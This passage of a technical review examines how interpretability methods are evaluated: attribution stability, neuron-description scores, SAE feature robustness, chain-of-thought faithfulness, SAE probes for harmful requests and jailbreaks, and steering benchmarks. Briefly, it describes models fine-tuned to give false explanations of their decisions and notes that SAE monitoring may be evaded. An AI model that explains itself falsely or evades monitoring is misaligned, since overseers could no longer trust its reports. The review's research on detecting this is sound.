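Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs. At the input (3, 1) the gradient is (1, 3), because the output responds three times as strongly to the second number. At (1, 3) the gradient is (3, 1). A constant explanation of (1, 1) is more robust than the gradient, but only because it doesn't reflect this reversal. If the second number in (3, 1) falls by 0.5, the output falls by 1.5. The gradient predicts this exactly, while the constant explanation predicts a fall of 0.5.

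Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, found that an explanation can be stable without identifying useful inputs. Their stability score is 1/(1 + drift), where drift is the average distance between explanations before and after a change. A constant explanation scored 1.00 for stability over time, but a linear model trained on its top-ranked inputs explained none of the variance. Gradient × input scored only 0.21, although a linear model trained on its top-ranked inputs explained 87% of the variance.

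The 0.21 may not be a fault, because it compares explanations at successive time steps, when the inputs themselves have changed. Under faint noise, gradient × input had a drift of 0.136, which gives a score of 0.88. On brain recordings, integrated gradients scored 0.977 for stability over time, which Sengupta and colleagues take as a sign that it follows the structure of the recordings. But in their table, random attributions, a useful null model, had a drift of only 0.0042, which gives a higher score of 0.996.

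One way to combine the two kinds of change into a single score is to take the share of important changes that alter an explanation and subtract the share of harmless changes that do. An explanation that changes in 70% of important cases and 10% of harmless ones would score 0.60. An explanation that never changes scores 0, and so does one that changes at random every time.

It can be hard to tell which changes are harmless. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) replaced words with synonyms and kept only the replacements that barely changed the model's output. This excludes synonyms that clearly affect the output, but a model can also reach the same output in a different way. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "gripping", and the model responds weakly to a synonym for "superb". It might rely more on "gripping" and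 be just as confident, in which case a faithful explanation should change.

### Changing the concept labels

Scores for explanations can be insensitive too. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought the methods of 19 studies into a common framework and tested 18 scores. Every score in this framework compares a neuron's activations across inputs with the presence or absence of the described concept in those inputs, as determined by people, a labelled data set or another model.

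One example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron is active. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, measures the overlap between these two sets of inputs.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
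|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Recall can't distinguish the correct description "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog", which is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues built a general test for each error. The *missing labels test* deletes each positive concept label with probability one half. The *extra labels test* adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. Both changes make a correct description worse, so its score should fall.

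A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. It had to meet this threshold both for real neurons from vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. Five scores clearly passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real neurons.

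| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The main cause of failure is that many neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 of 10,000 passages and a description identifies exactly those five. If the description also matched five wrong passages, accuracy would fall only from 1 to 0.9995, because the other 9,990 passages would still be classified correctly, but F1 would fall to 0.67, correlation to 0.71 and IoU to 0.50. The problem is especially relevant to SAE features, which are designed to be active rarely.

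Correlation passes when researchers compute it on all inputs or a uniform sample, but fails when half of the sample comes from the neuron's strongest activations. Wrong labels scattered over thousands of inputs seldom fall on the few random inputs in such a sample, so they seldom change the score. Several well-known studies of language models sampled this way to save money. SAEBench's detection test also relies mostly on strongly activating passages, so it probably has similar trouble detecting descriptions that are too broad.

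Both tests make changes that should lower a score. A score that passes them may still respond to changes that shouldn't affect it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. In the pet example, "pet" has a cosine of 1.00 and "animal" 0.71. Adding 1 to the neuron's activation on every picture doesn't change the differences in activation between pictures or the neuron's correlation with either concept, but it lowers the cosine for "pet" to 0.89 and raises that for "animal" to 0.95.

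They also tested the measures on neurons whose function was known, such as those that output a network's final classification, and checked whether correct descriptions scored higher than incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Precision reached 0.80, almost as high as F1, even though it had failed the missing labels test. It may have done well here because most of the incorrect descriptions were unrelated concepts rather than narrower versions of the correct one.

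### One changed token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how SAE features respond when one token of a text changes. They used texts of roughly 5 to 30 tokens and SAEs for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They searched automatically for the single token replacement or addition that would change the active features most.

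After the change, only about 20–30% of the original text's most active features were still among the most active. The unrelated text paired with each original for comparison shared less than 30% of its top features, or less than 35% for the smallest model. An altered text could therefore share about as few top features with its original as an unrelated text did. A search targeting individual features could switch more than 60% of them on or off, and about 90% when the aim was to turn a feature off.

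The model's activations seemed to change much less. Li, Srinivas and colleagues trained probes to recognise a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful or a review positive. After the change, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The evidence about the model's own output is more limited. The researchers read the model's summaries of the texts and found that these sometimes differed but rarely reflected the new token.

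However, an SAE calculates its features from the model's activations, so the features cannot change unless the activations do. A probe for one broad property could miss large changes in everything else. The comparison is also uneven, because a yes-or-no answer is much easier to preserve than a list of top features, which can change when several features have similar strengths. Training the same kind of probe on the SAE features would be fairer. If that probe also kept its accuracy, the features would still contain the information it uses, even though the list of top features is fragile.

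The changes were also probably not all harmless. Li, Srinivas and colleagues assume that changes in meaning are roughly proportional to the number of edited tokens, but replacing "good" with "bad" takes only one edit. Their synonym test mostly avoids this problem. A language model replaced one word with a synonym that wasn't chosen to disturb the features, and 66–73% of the top features remained. None of the individual features they tracked switched on or off, but these were the most or least active ones and therefore the hardest to switch.

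The results suggest that a single strong feature in ordinary text can probably still be tracked after the text is reworded, but that the full list of active features is likely to change. Even a strong feature may be unreliable if people have a reason to evade the monitoring.

### Consistent answers and unused reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and researchers can test these explanations by removing the facts that they cite. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 medical exam questions to six models, which makes 900 pairs of model and question. *Answer consistency* is the share of ten runs that give the same answer, at a setting that adds some randomness to the model's choices. For the *Causal Faithfulness Score*, a model names five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers remove each from the question in turn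 and ask again:

Causal Faithfulness Score = number of concepts whose removal changes the answer / number of concepts

The score averaged 0.233, and its rank correlation with answer consistency was −0.47. The correlation was negative for all six models, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a consistent model may rely on a stable shortcut and justify it afterwards with plausible medical reasons.

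Part of this negative correlation probably results from how the measures are defined. An answer that stays the same in every version of the question gets a faithfulness score of zero by definition. The correlation is not inevitable, because a model could give the same answer in all ten runs and still change it whenever a relevant fact is missing. But consistency could lower the score in at least two ways without making the explanation any less faithful.

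One is randomness. Suppose removing a concept has no effect, but the model samples its answer anew each time. If it gives its main answer with probability p and one other answer otherwise, two samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 0.42 for a consistency (p) of 0.70, 0.18 for 0.90 and 0 for 1.00. Using the average consistency of each of the six models gives a mean of about 0.20, not far below the actual 0.233. The 0.20 is closer to an upper limit, because variation in consistency between questions lowers it, and it applies only if the models' answers were equally random after a removal.

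The worked example suggests that such noise did occur. The model cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", and both counted as causes of its answer. These are conclusions about the patient, and the published summary of the case mentions neither. If neither was there to remove, something else must have changed the answers.

The medical model MedGemma had a faithfulness score of 0.90 on its least consistent questions, while choosing among the five options at random would change the answer only 80% of the time, so noise can't explain everything. But this group probably contains few questions, and the model may have found their top options almost equally likely, which is the other possible cause of a negative correlation.

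Suppose a model's preference for answer A over answer B is 0.5 on one question and 3 on another, and a cited concept contributes 1 to the preference on each. Removing the concept changes the preferred answer to the first question but not to the second. If the preference is a difference in log-odds, the model would answer A about 67% of the time on the first question and 99% on the second at the setting used for the ten runs. The less consistent answer therefore gets the higher faithfulness score, even though the model uses the concept equally in both. This may also be why incorrect answers had a higher average score (0.398) than correct ones (0.212).

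An older score for written reasoning has a similar problem. It counts reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it, so a model that is right 90% of the time both with and without reasoning will be scored as unfaithful on at least 80% of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) corrected this score for models' preference for certain answer letters and found that accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in the corrected score.

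Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, also used human judgements to test a score that measures how much the probability of a model's answer changes when steps are removed from its reasoning. Given one explanation that people had labelled faithful and one they had labelled unfaithful, the score ranked the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, so removing the step may barely change its answer.

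Three controls would help separate these explanations for the −0.47. The researchers could ask each unedited question again to measure how often the answer changes without an edit, then subtract that rate from the rate with edits. They could also remove facts that the model did not cite, and record the change in the answer's probability instead of whether the answer flips. If consistent answers still depended less on their cited concepts, the case for stable shortcuts would be much stronger.

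### From robustness to faithfulness

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic and argues that robust and reproducible explanations should help uncover faithful ones. This is plausible because an explanation that fits by accident, unlike one that describes the model's actual computation, should eventually fail on new inputs.

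How well this works depends on the new inputs. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron that makes a translation system choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, "active for doctors" and "active for men" explain the neuron equally well. Both explanations would pass any number of tests on similar sentences, but a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor would distinguish them. Lee and colleagues accept that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, and their definition of robustness includes tests outside the training distribution. A constant explanation would fail such tests if they included changes that should alter the explanation.

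The evidence they cite for robustness is weaker than the argument. Yin and colleagues built explanation methods with techniques from research on adversarial attacks, and found that one did best on stability under synonyms and on a related test with small perturbations. But they treat both tests as definitions of faithfulness, so their results cannot show that stability predicts faithfulness measured in some other way. Their criteria also often gave conflicting results. On film reviews, plain gradients had a stability of 0.85 and occlusion, which replaces one word at a time, had 0.60, but removing the words that occlusion rated most important lowered the model's output more (0.50 against 0.37).

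Yeh and colleagues offer a stronger argument for a more limited claim. Averaging an explanation over slightly altered copies of the input makes it less sensitive, and they prove a limit on what this does to its accuracy:

infidelity after averaging ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the nearby explanations

C₁ is small if the model's response varies little between nearby inputs, relative to the size of the explanations' errors. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains when those errors are averaged. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, averaging the explanations reduces infidelity by at least 37.5%. The formula is only meaningful for C₁ below 0.25, a stricter limit than the one stated in the theorem. If all the nearby explanations make the same error, C₂ is 1 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

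In experiments on handwritten digits, averaging reduced the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, it reduced the sensitivity of a gradient-based map from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. The benefit has a limit, because averaging over ever larger changes would eventually make the explanation nearly constant.

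Robustness is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the explanations' errors differ from one test to the next and the tests would expose any errors they share. The explanation must also depend on what the model learned, which cannot be assumed because randomised networks also score highly. If two mechanisms work equally well, as in the invented example of a circuit that copies a name, a search can return the same one in every bootstrap test and still miss the other.

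Making the model more robust does not guarantee faithful explanations either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) trained image classifiers to avoid misleading shortcuts. One training method made the classifiers more robust when the shortcut changed but could make their explanations less faithful.

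## Whether better scores mean better results in use

An interpretability score gains support if it predicts success at tasks people care about, such as catching harmful requests or steering a model. This criterion evidence appeals to interpretability researchers because they can often measure success on a task without knowing how the network works.

Discussions of SAEs often merge the question of whether a method beats simple alternatives with the question of whether its higher-scoring versions do better than its lower-scoring ones. The answers can differ. For example, if three SAEs have interpretability scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and classifiers built on them are 80%, 85% and 90% accurate, the score predicts accuracy perfectly across the three SAEs. An ordinary probe that is 95% accurate would still be a better classifier than any of them.

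### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines from a language model's activations. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, selected by the same method as in SAEBench's sparse probing. The ordinary classifiers used five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full activations. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

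Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task and then applies it to new examples. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would have had if the researchers had tried many and reported the best. With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when there were very few examples or one class was rare. They did not beat logistic regression overall when the researchers mislabelled some training examples or changed the language or style of the test texts. One feature recognised "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French.

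How often SAE probes win depends on the strength of the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes did slightly better than baselines when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way to combine information across words. These percentages match 9, 1 and 4 wins in 46 tasks, so the final drop appears to depend on about five tasks.

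Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other data sets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features did not fit even the training data well. About 20 features combined fit it well, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

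The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find similar flaws, but they could also find them with ordinary probes.

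### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether methods could detect concepts in text and steer a model towards them. They took 500 concepts from machine-written descriptions of SAE features for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For steering, a language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

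steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

It is zero if any of the three grades is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
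| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest possible steering score above zero is 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the texts steered with SAE features got a zero on one or more of the three grades.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. Using labelled examples to find SAE features made concept detection much better but did not improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. A score that predicts success on one of these tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of success on the other.

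#### Better choices of features

Later studies obtained much better steering from SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that respond to words in the input from features that promote words in the output. They estimated the second property by strengthening a feature on a neutral prompt and measuring how much more likely its associated words became. One feature that responded to "primary" had almost no such effect, and strong steering with it produced text like "school school school". A feature that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both properties.

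Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with a strong effect on the output:

| Layer | SAE score in *AxBench* | Rerun, all features | Rerun, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original scores. Compared with the paper's own rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The selected features also cover only some of the concepts, and these might be easier for every method, whereas the published scores for rival methods cover all the concepts.

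Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features active in posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. For several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so simpler concepts probably explain part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen used the published LoRA scores and did not rerun LoRA on the new concepts.

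These studies weaken the case that SAEs are bad at steering, but they don't change the case for prompting as the practical choice. In the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for than for acting on known ones. The question-mark feature is a small example. Most of the comparisons above name the concept in advance, which gives supervised methods an advantage they would not have in a search for unknown problems.

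### Predicting models that do not explain themselves

The task in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is to predict a model's decisions. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of those fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest received no training in explaining their decisions.

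GPT-5.1 then saw ten decisions by a copy, usually with the output of one interpretability tool, and inferred a rule. GPT-4.1 used this rule to make predictions for 90 other cases. This design tests whether a tool adds anything to what someone could learn by observing or questioning the model. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with 90% margins of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
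|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a tree-search program replaces GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model's explanations of its own behavior were truthful, they were more useful than any tool. Otherwise, only gradients and a related method, relevance patching, gave consistent improvements.

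The tree-search program in the last row makes those improvements look less impressive. It finds decision trees that fit the ten decisions and takes a majority vote, without looking inside the model. It matched plain gradients and came within 0.2 to 3.1 points of relevance patching, but it has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a decision tree.

Relevance patching revealed more than the gain in accuracy suggests. For four-field rules in models without trained explanations, it raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, but it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0% to 56.7%. Predicting a decision also requires knowing the cut-off values and the order in which the tree combines the fields, which are hard to infer from ten cases.

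The SAE results have a different explanation. Zhong and colleagues found that the SAEs' raw scores separated relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance, so the scores gave GPT-5.1 little useful information. However, they used public SAEs made for the original Gemma model, so the SAEs may have lacked features for rules that the model learned later.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

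In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's autointerpretability score and steering performance with the *AxBench* method. The rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

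The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 active features and −0.22 at 520. Each sparsity level contained only 15 SAEs, so most of these correlations could be due to chance. Each level also mixed SAEs from three language models. If one model's features are easier both to describe and to steer with, that would raise the correlation even if better-described SAEs steered no better than others from the same model.

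Some of the overall correlation may come from the descriptions. A poor description can lower both the interpretability score and the steering score, even if the feature would steer well towards some other concept, because the steering score depends on whether the feature produces the described concept.

#### After selecting features

Wang and colleagues also tried to select the features that steer best. They strengthened each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Keeping features with large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on the smaller Gemma model, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on the larger Gemma model.

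They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the selection method of Arad and colleagues. From the averages in their table, the improvements are 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The 52.52% figure may be an average of percentage changes for individual SAEs, which would give heavy weight to SAEs with low scores. They also tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which can inflate the result unless the final test uses new data.

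Wang and colleagues correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain in steering score from feature selection. The correlation was −0.069, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07, and they conclude that interpretability is irrelevant or even harmful among the best steering features. But an SAE's percentage gain doesn't show how well it steers after selection. Suppose selection doubles one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. Their percentage gains are equal, but the second SAE still steers twice as well. If it also has the higher interpretability score, that score still predicts which SAE steers better. Testing the conclusion would require correlating the final steering scores with the interpretability of the selected features.

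Evidence about individual features is mixed. Arad and colleagues found that features closely tied to input words were relatively poor for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour were not the best set for steering towards it. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose features whose activity matched a tag, without checking their effect on the output, and these steered better than random features even with the original machine-written descriptions. A tag such as "baseball" covers the topic of a whole post, so a matching feature may be more useful for steering than one that recognises a single word.

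Other common measures of SAE quality also predict usefulness poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant advantage for newer designs. Subhash and Josh suggest in a post about the same project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. This fits the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which an SAE could reconstruct well without finding the true features.

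### Accurate predictions and stable explanations

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found no association between the accuracy of models' predictions and the stability of their explanations. They studied data in tables, where an explanation might rank the columns by their importance to a model's predictions. They fitted models to many random samples of the same data and compared the resulting explanations. The explanations were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions.

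Overlapping information is one possible reason. If a table lists both a house's floor area and its number of rooms, a model might predict prices equally well from either column. A small change in the data could then reverse the ranking of the two columns without affecting accuracy. A more accurate model could have the same problem.

The study measures how well the models predict, but not how useful their explanations are. Its results show that a model's explanations need to be tested separately from its accuracy, but not whether stable explanations help people more than unstable ones.

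### When a task result counts against an explanation

A feature can help with a classification task without representing the concept being classified. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature described as responding to strings of numbers and mathematical notation identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Another, which responded mainly to punctuation, distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. A feature can also represent the relevant concept but have an inaccurate description. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description mentioned only the names of researchers and authors.

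Conversely, a true explanation can score worse than a simple baseline. Suppose a model's judgement that a request is harmful is the sum of 200 independent concepts of equal weight, and an SAE has found all of them perfectly. A probe limited to 16 of the SAE's features captures only 8% of the variation in the sum, a correlation of 0.28 with the model's judgement. An ordinary linear probe can learn the whole sum as one direction. Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both acknowledge that even a perfect set of features might offer little or no advantage in their tests.

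Errors in measuring success add to the problem. The unfiltered SAE score at layer 31 was 0.140 in *AxBench* and 0.387 in the rerun by Arad and colleagues, a larger difference than feature selection made. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable language-model judge may explain the difference between the two scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that clearly contained the intended concept but received a concept score of zero. In a small trial, students also gave some texts higher grades than the language model did.

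Poor performance on a task counts against an explanation when the explanation implies that the task should succeed. For example, a feature's failure in French is evidence against the claim that it represents living rooms in any language, but not against the claim that it represents only the English phrase. In *Pando*, the SAE scores failed to identify the relevant fields, which counts against using the scores to explain the decisions. The low accuracy of relevance patching on four-field rules is weaker evidence against its explanations, because someone could know the right fields without knowing the cut-off values.

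Smith and colleagues avoided the limit on the number of features by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which draws on every feature. This probe scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on new examples of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the new data sets and jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the second gap to 0.039. The gap suggests that the SAE leaves out information in the model's activations. The concept of a harmful request may also be too complex for a handful of features, but that would not explain this gap.

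## Whether consistency, robustness and usefulness measure one construct

Researchers could add up scores for consistency, robustness and usefulness if all three reflected one underlying quality, such as faithfulness. A poor score on one would then cast doubt on the others. But an explanation method can do well on one and badly on another, without any error, if the three reflect different qualities.

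### Measuring the same objects

Comparing consistency, robustness and usefulness can be a category mistake, because they are often properties of different things: scores, explanations, and a method's use in a particular task. For example, a grading program can return steady scores, a heat map can stay the same when someone adds noise to a photograph, and SAE probes can catch harmful requests. These three facts cannot correlate, because a correlation requires several measurements of each of many objects.

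A researcher could investigate the question by choosing one kind of object, such as 200 recipes for training an SAE that differ in design, dictionary size and sparsity. The researcher would measure each recipe's consistency between training runs, robustness to reworded text and usefulness for steering or detection, and repeat each measurement to estimate its reliability.

The correlations described so far were computed across different kinds of objects. The weak correlation between interpretability and steering is across SAEs, as are Chanin's average ranking agreements of 0.44 and 0.08. The correlation of −0.47 between consistency and causal faithfulness is across model-question pairs, and it uses the consistency of the model's answers, not its explanations. Klein and colleagues come closer to the right design because they ranked the same 17 saliency methods on faithfulness, robustness and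 complexity, but not on usefulness in a separate task.

A result at one level also may not hold at another. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a model of differences between people implies almost nothing about processes within one person. Similarly, recipes that produce more robust features might produce more useful SAEs, while the most robust features within each SAE might be poor for steering, perhaps because they respond to single words.

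### The one-factor model

The simplest way to state that several scores measure one thing is the one-factor model. With every score rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it is

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is the unobserved quality that the scores share, and a loading is the correlation between one score and the factor. The remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, so two scores can correlate only through the factor:

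correlation of two scores = loading of the first × loading of the second

Suppose consistency and robustness correlate at 0.4, consistency and usefulness at 0.3, and robustness and usefulness at 0.5. The loading of consistency is then √(0.4 × 0.3 / 0.5), or about 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.82 for robustness and 0.61 for usefulness. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all three correlations exactly.

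This perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor. The model has three unknown loadings and only three correlations to match, so it can fit almost any three positive correlations.

A few patterns of correlation rule out a single factor. If there were only one factor, the product of the three correlations would equal the square of the product of the three loadings, so it could not be negative. Correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 are therefore excluded, provided that the sample is large enough to be sure of the signs. Reversing one measure's scale changes the signs of two correlations, so the product stays negative. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 are also excluded, because one loading would have to be 1.46, and a loading is itself a correlation, which cannot exceed 1.

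A common factor could still underlie the scores if two of the correlations between them are negative. But it would raise one score and lower another, so it would be odd to call it the general quality of an explanation.

Testing the single-factor model requires more than three scores. With k scores, the model estimates k loadings from k(k − 1)/2 correlations, which leaves k(k − 3)/2 degrees of freedom for testing it. There are none with three scores, two with four and nine with six. If the researcher adds a second usefulness score with a loading of 0.50, the model predicts that it will correlate at 0.24 with consistency, 0.41 with robustness and 0.31 with the first usefulness score. If the two usefulness scores instead correlate at 0.60, they share variance that the single factor doesn't explain.

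Two scores from each family would also allow a comparison with a model of three correlated factors. That model has nine unknowns (six loadings and three correlations between factors), which can be estimated from the 15 correlations among the six scores.

#### What a good fit leaves open

A model can pass such tests and still misdescribe what the scores have in common. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden note that a single continuous factor implies the same correlations as a division into two types. Suppose half of the 200 recipes work and half fail, and the working ones average two within-group standard deviations higher on every score. If the scores are unrelated within each group, they still correlate at 0.50 across all 200 recipes. A one-factor model would fit, but it would not help in choosing between two working recipes.

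Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 language models to questions from six benchmarks. A single factor scored 0.06 on a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, and the most flexible structure scored 0.04. But the single factor predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the flexible structure. A structure that treats the benchmarks as unrelated had the worst misfit, 0.09, but predicted with an AUC of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues warn that flexible structures can fit accidental patterns in the data, and they refitted each one with questions shuffled between benchmarks as a control. They also note that many of the models are variants of a few originals, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. A sample of 200 SAEs trained on one language model would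 also be less informative than its size suggests.

### Noise and narrow range

Two scores for one construct can correlate weakly because both are noisy. Suppose a robustness score and a usefulness score have an observed correlation of 0.30, with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. Correcting for attenuation gives an estimated correlation between the true scores of 0.30/√(0.4 × 0.5), or 0.67.

The correction depends on which sources of error the reliabilities account for. If the researcher estimated them by rerunning two nearly deterministic programs, both reliabilities might be 0.95, and the corrected correlation would be only 0.32. If each score uses its own sample of text, the reliabilities also have to account for the error from drawing new samples.

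Correcting for noise also magnifies the uncertainty from a small sample. With 30 objects, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. Even if the reliabilities were known exactly, the corrected interval would be −0.15 to 1.33, which is compatible with both no relationship and a perfect one.

*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found that one faithfulness score correlated with others at around 0.5 to 0.65, but two scores showed no correlation with the rest. Because those two scores were also unreliable and could not separate the explanation methods statistically, their lack of correlation is poor evidence that they measure a different construct.

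A narrow range of objects can lower correlations in the same way. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even, choosing objects by one of the scores changes the correlation r to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of that score in the chosen group divided by its standard deviation in the full group. Suppose robustness and usefulness correlate at 0.60 across all recipes, but a researcher compares only recipes of similar robustness, whose scores are a third as spread out. The correlation falls to 0.24. Range could explain part of the difference between Chanin's two groups too, since the group with the lower agreement consisted of close variants.

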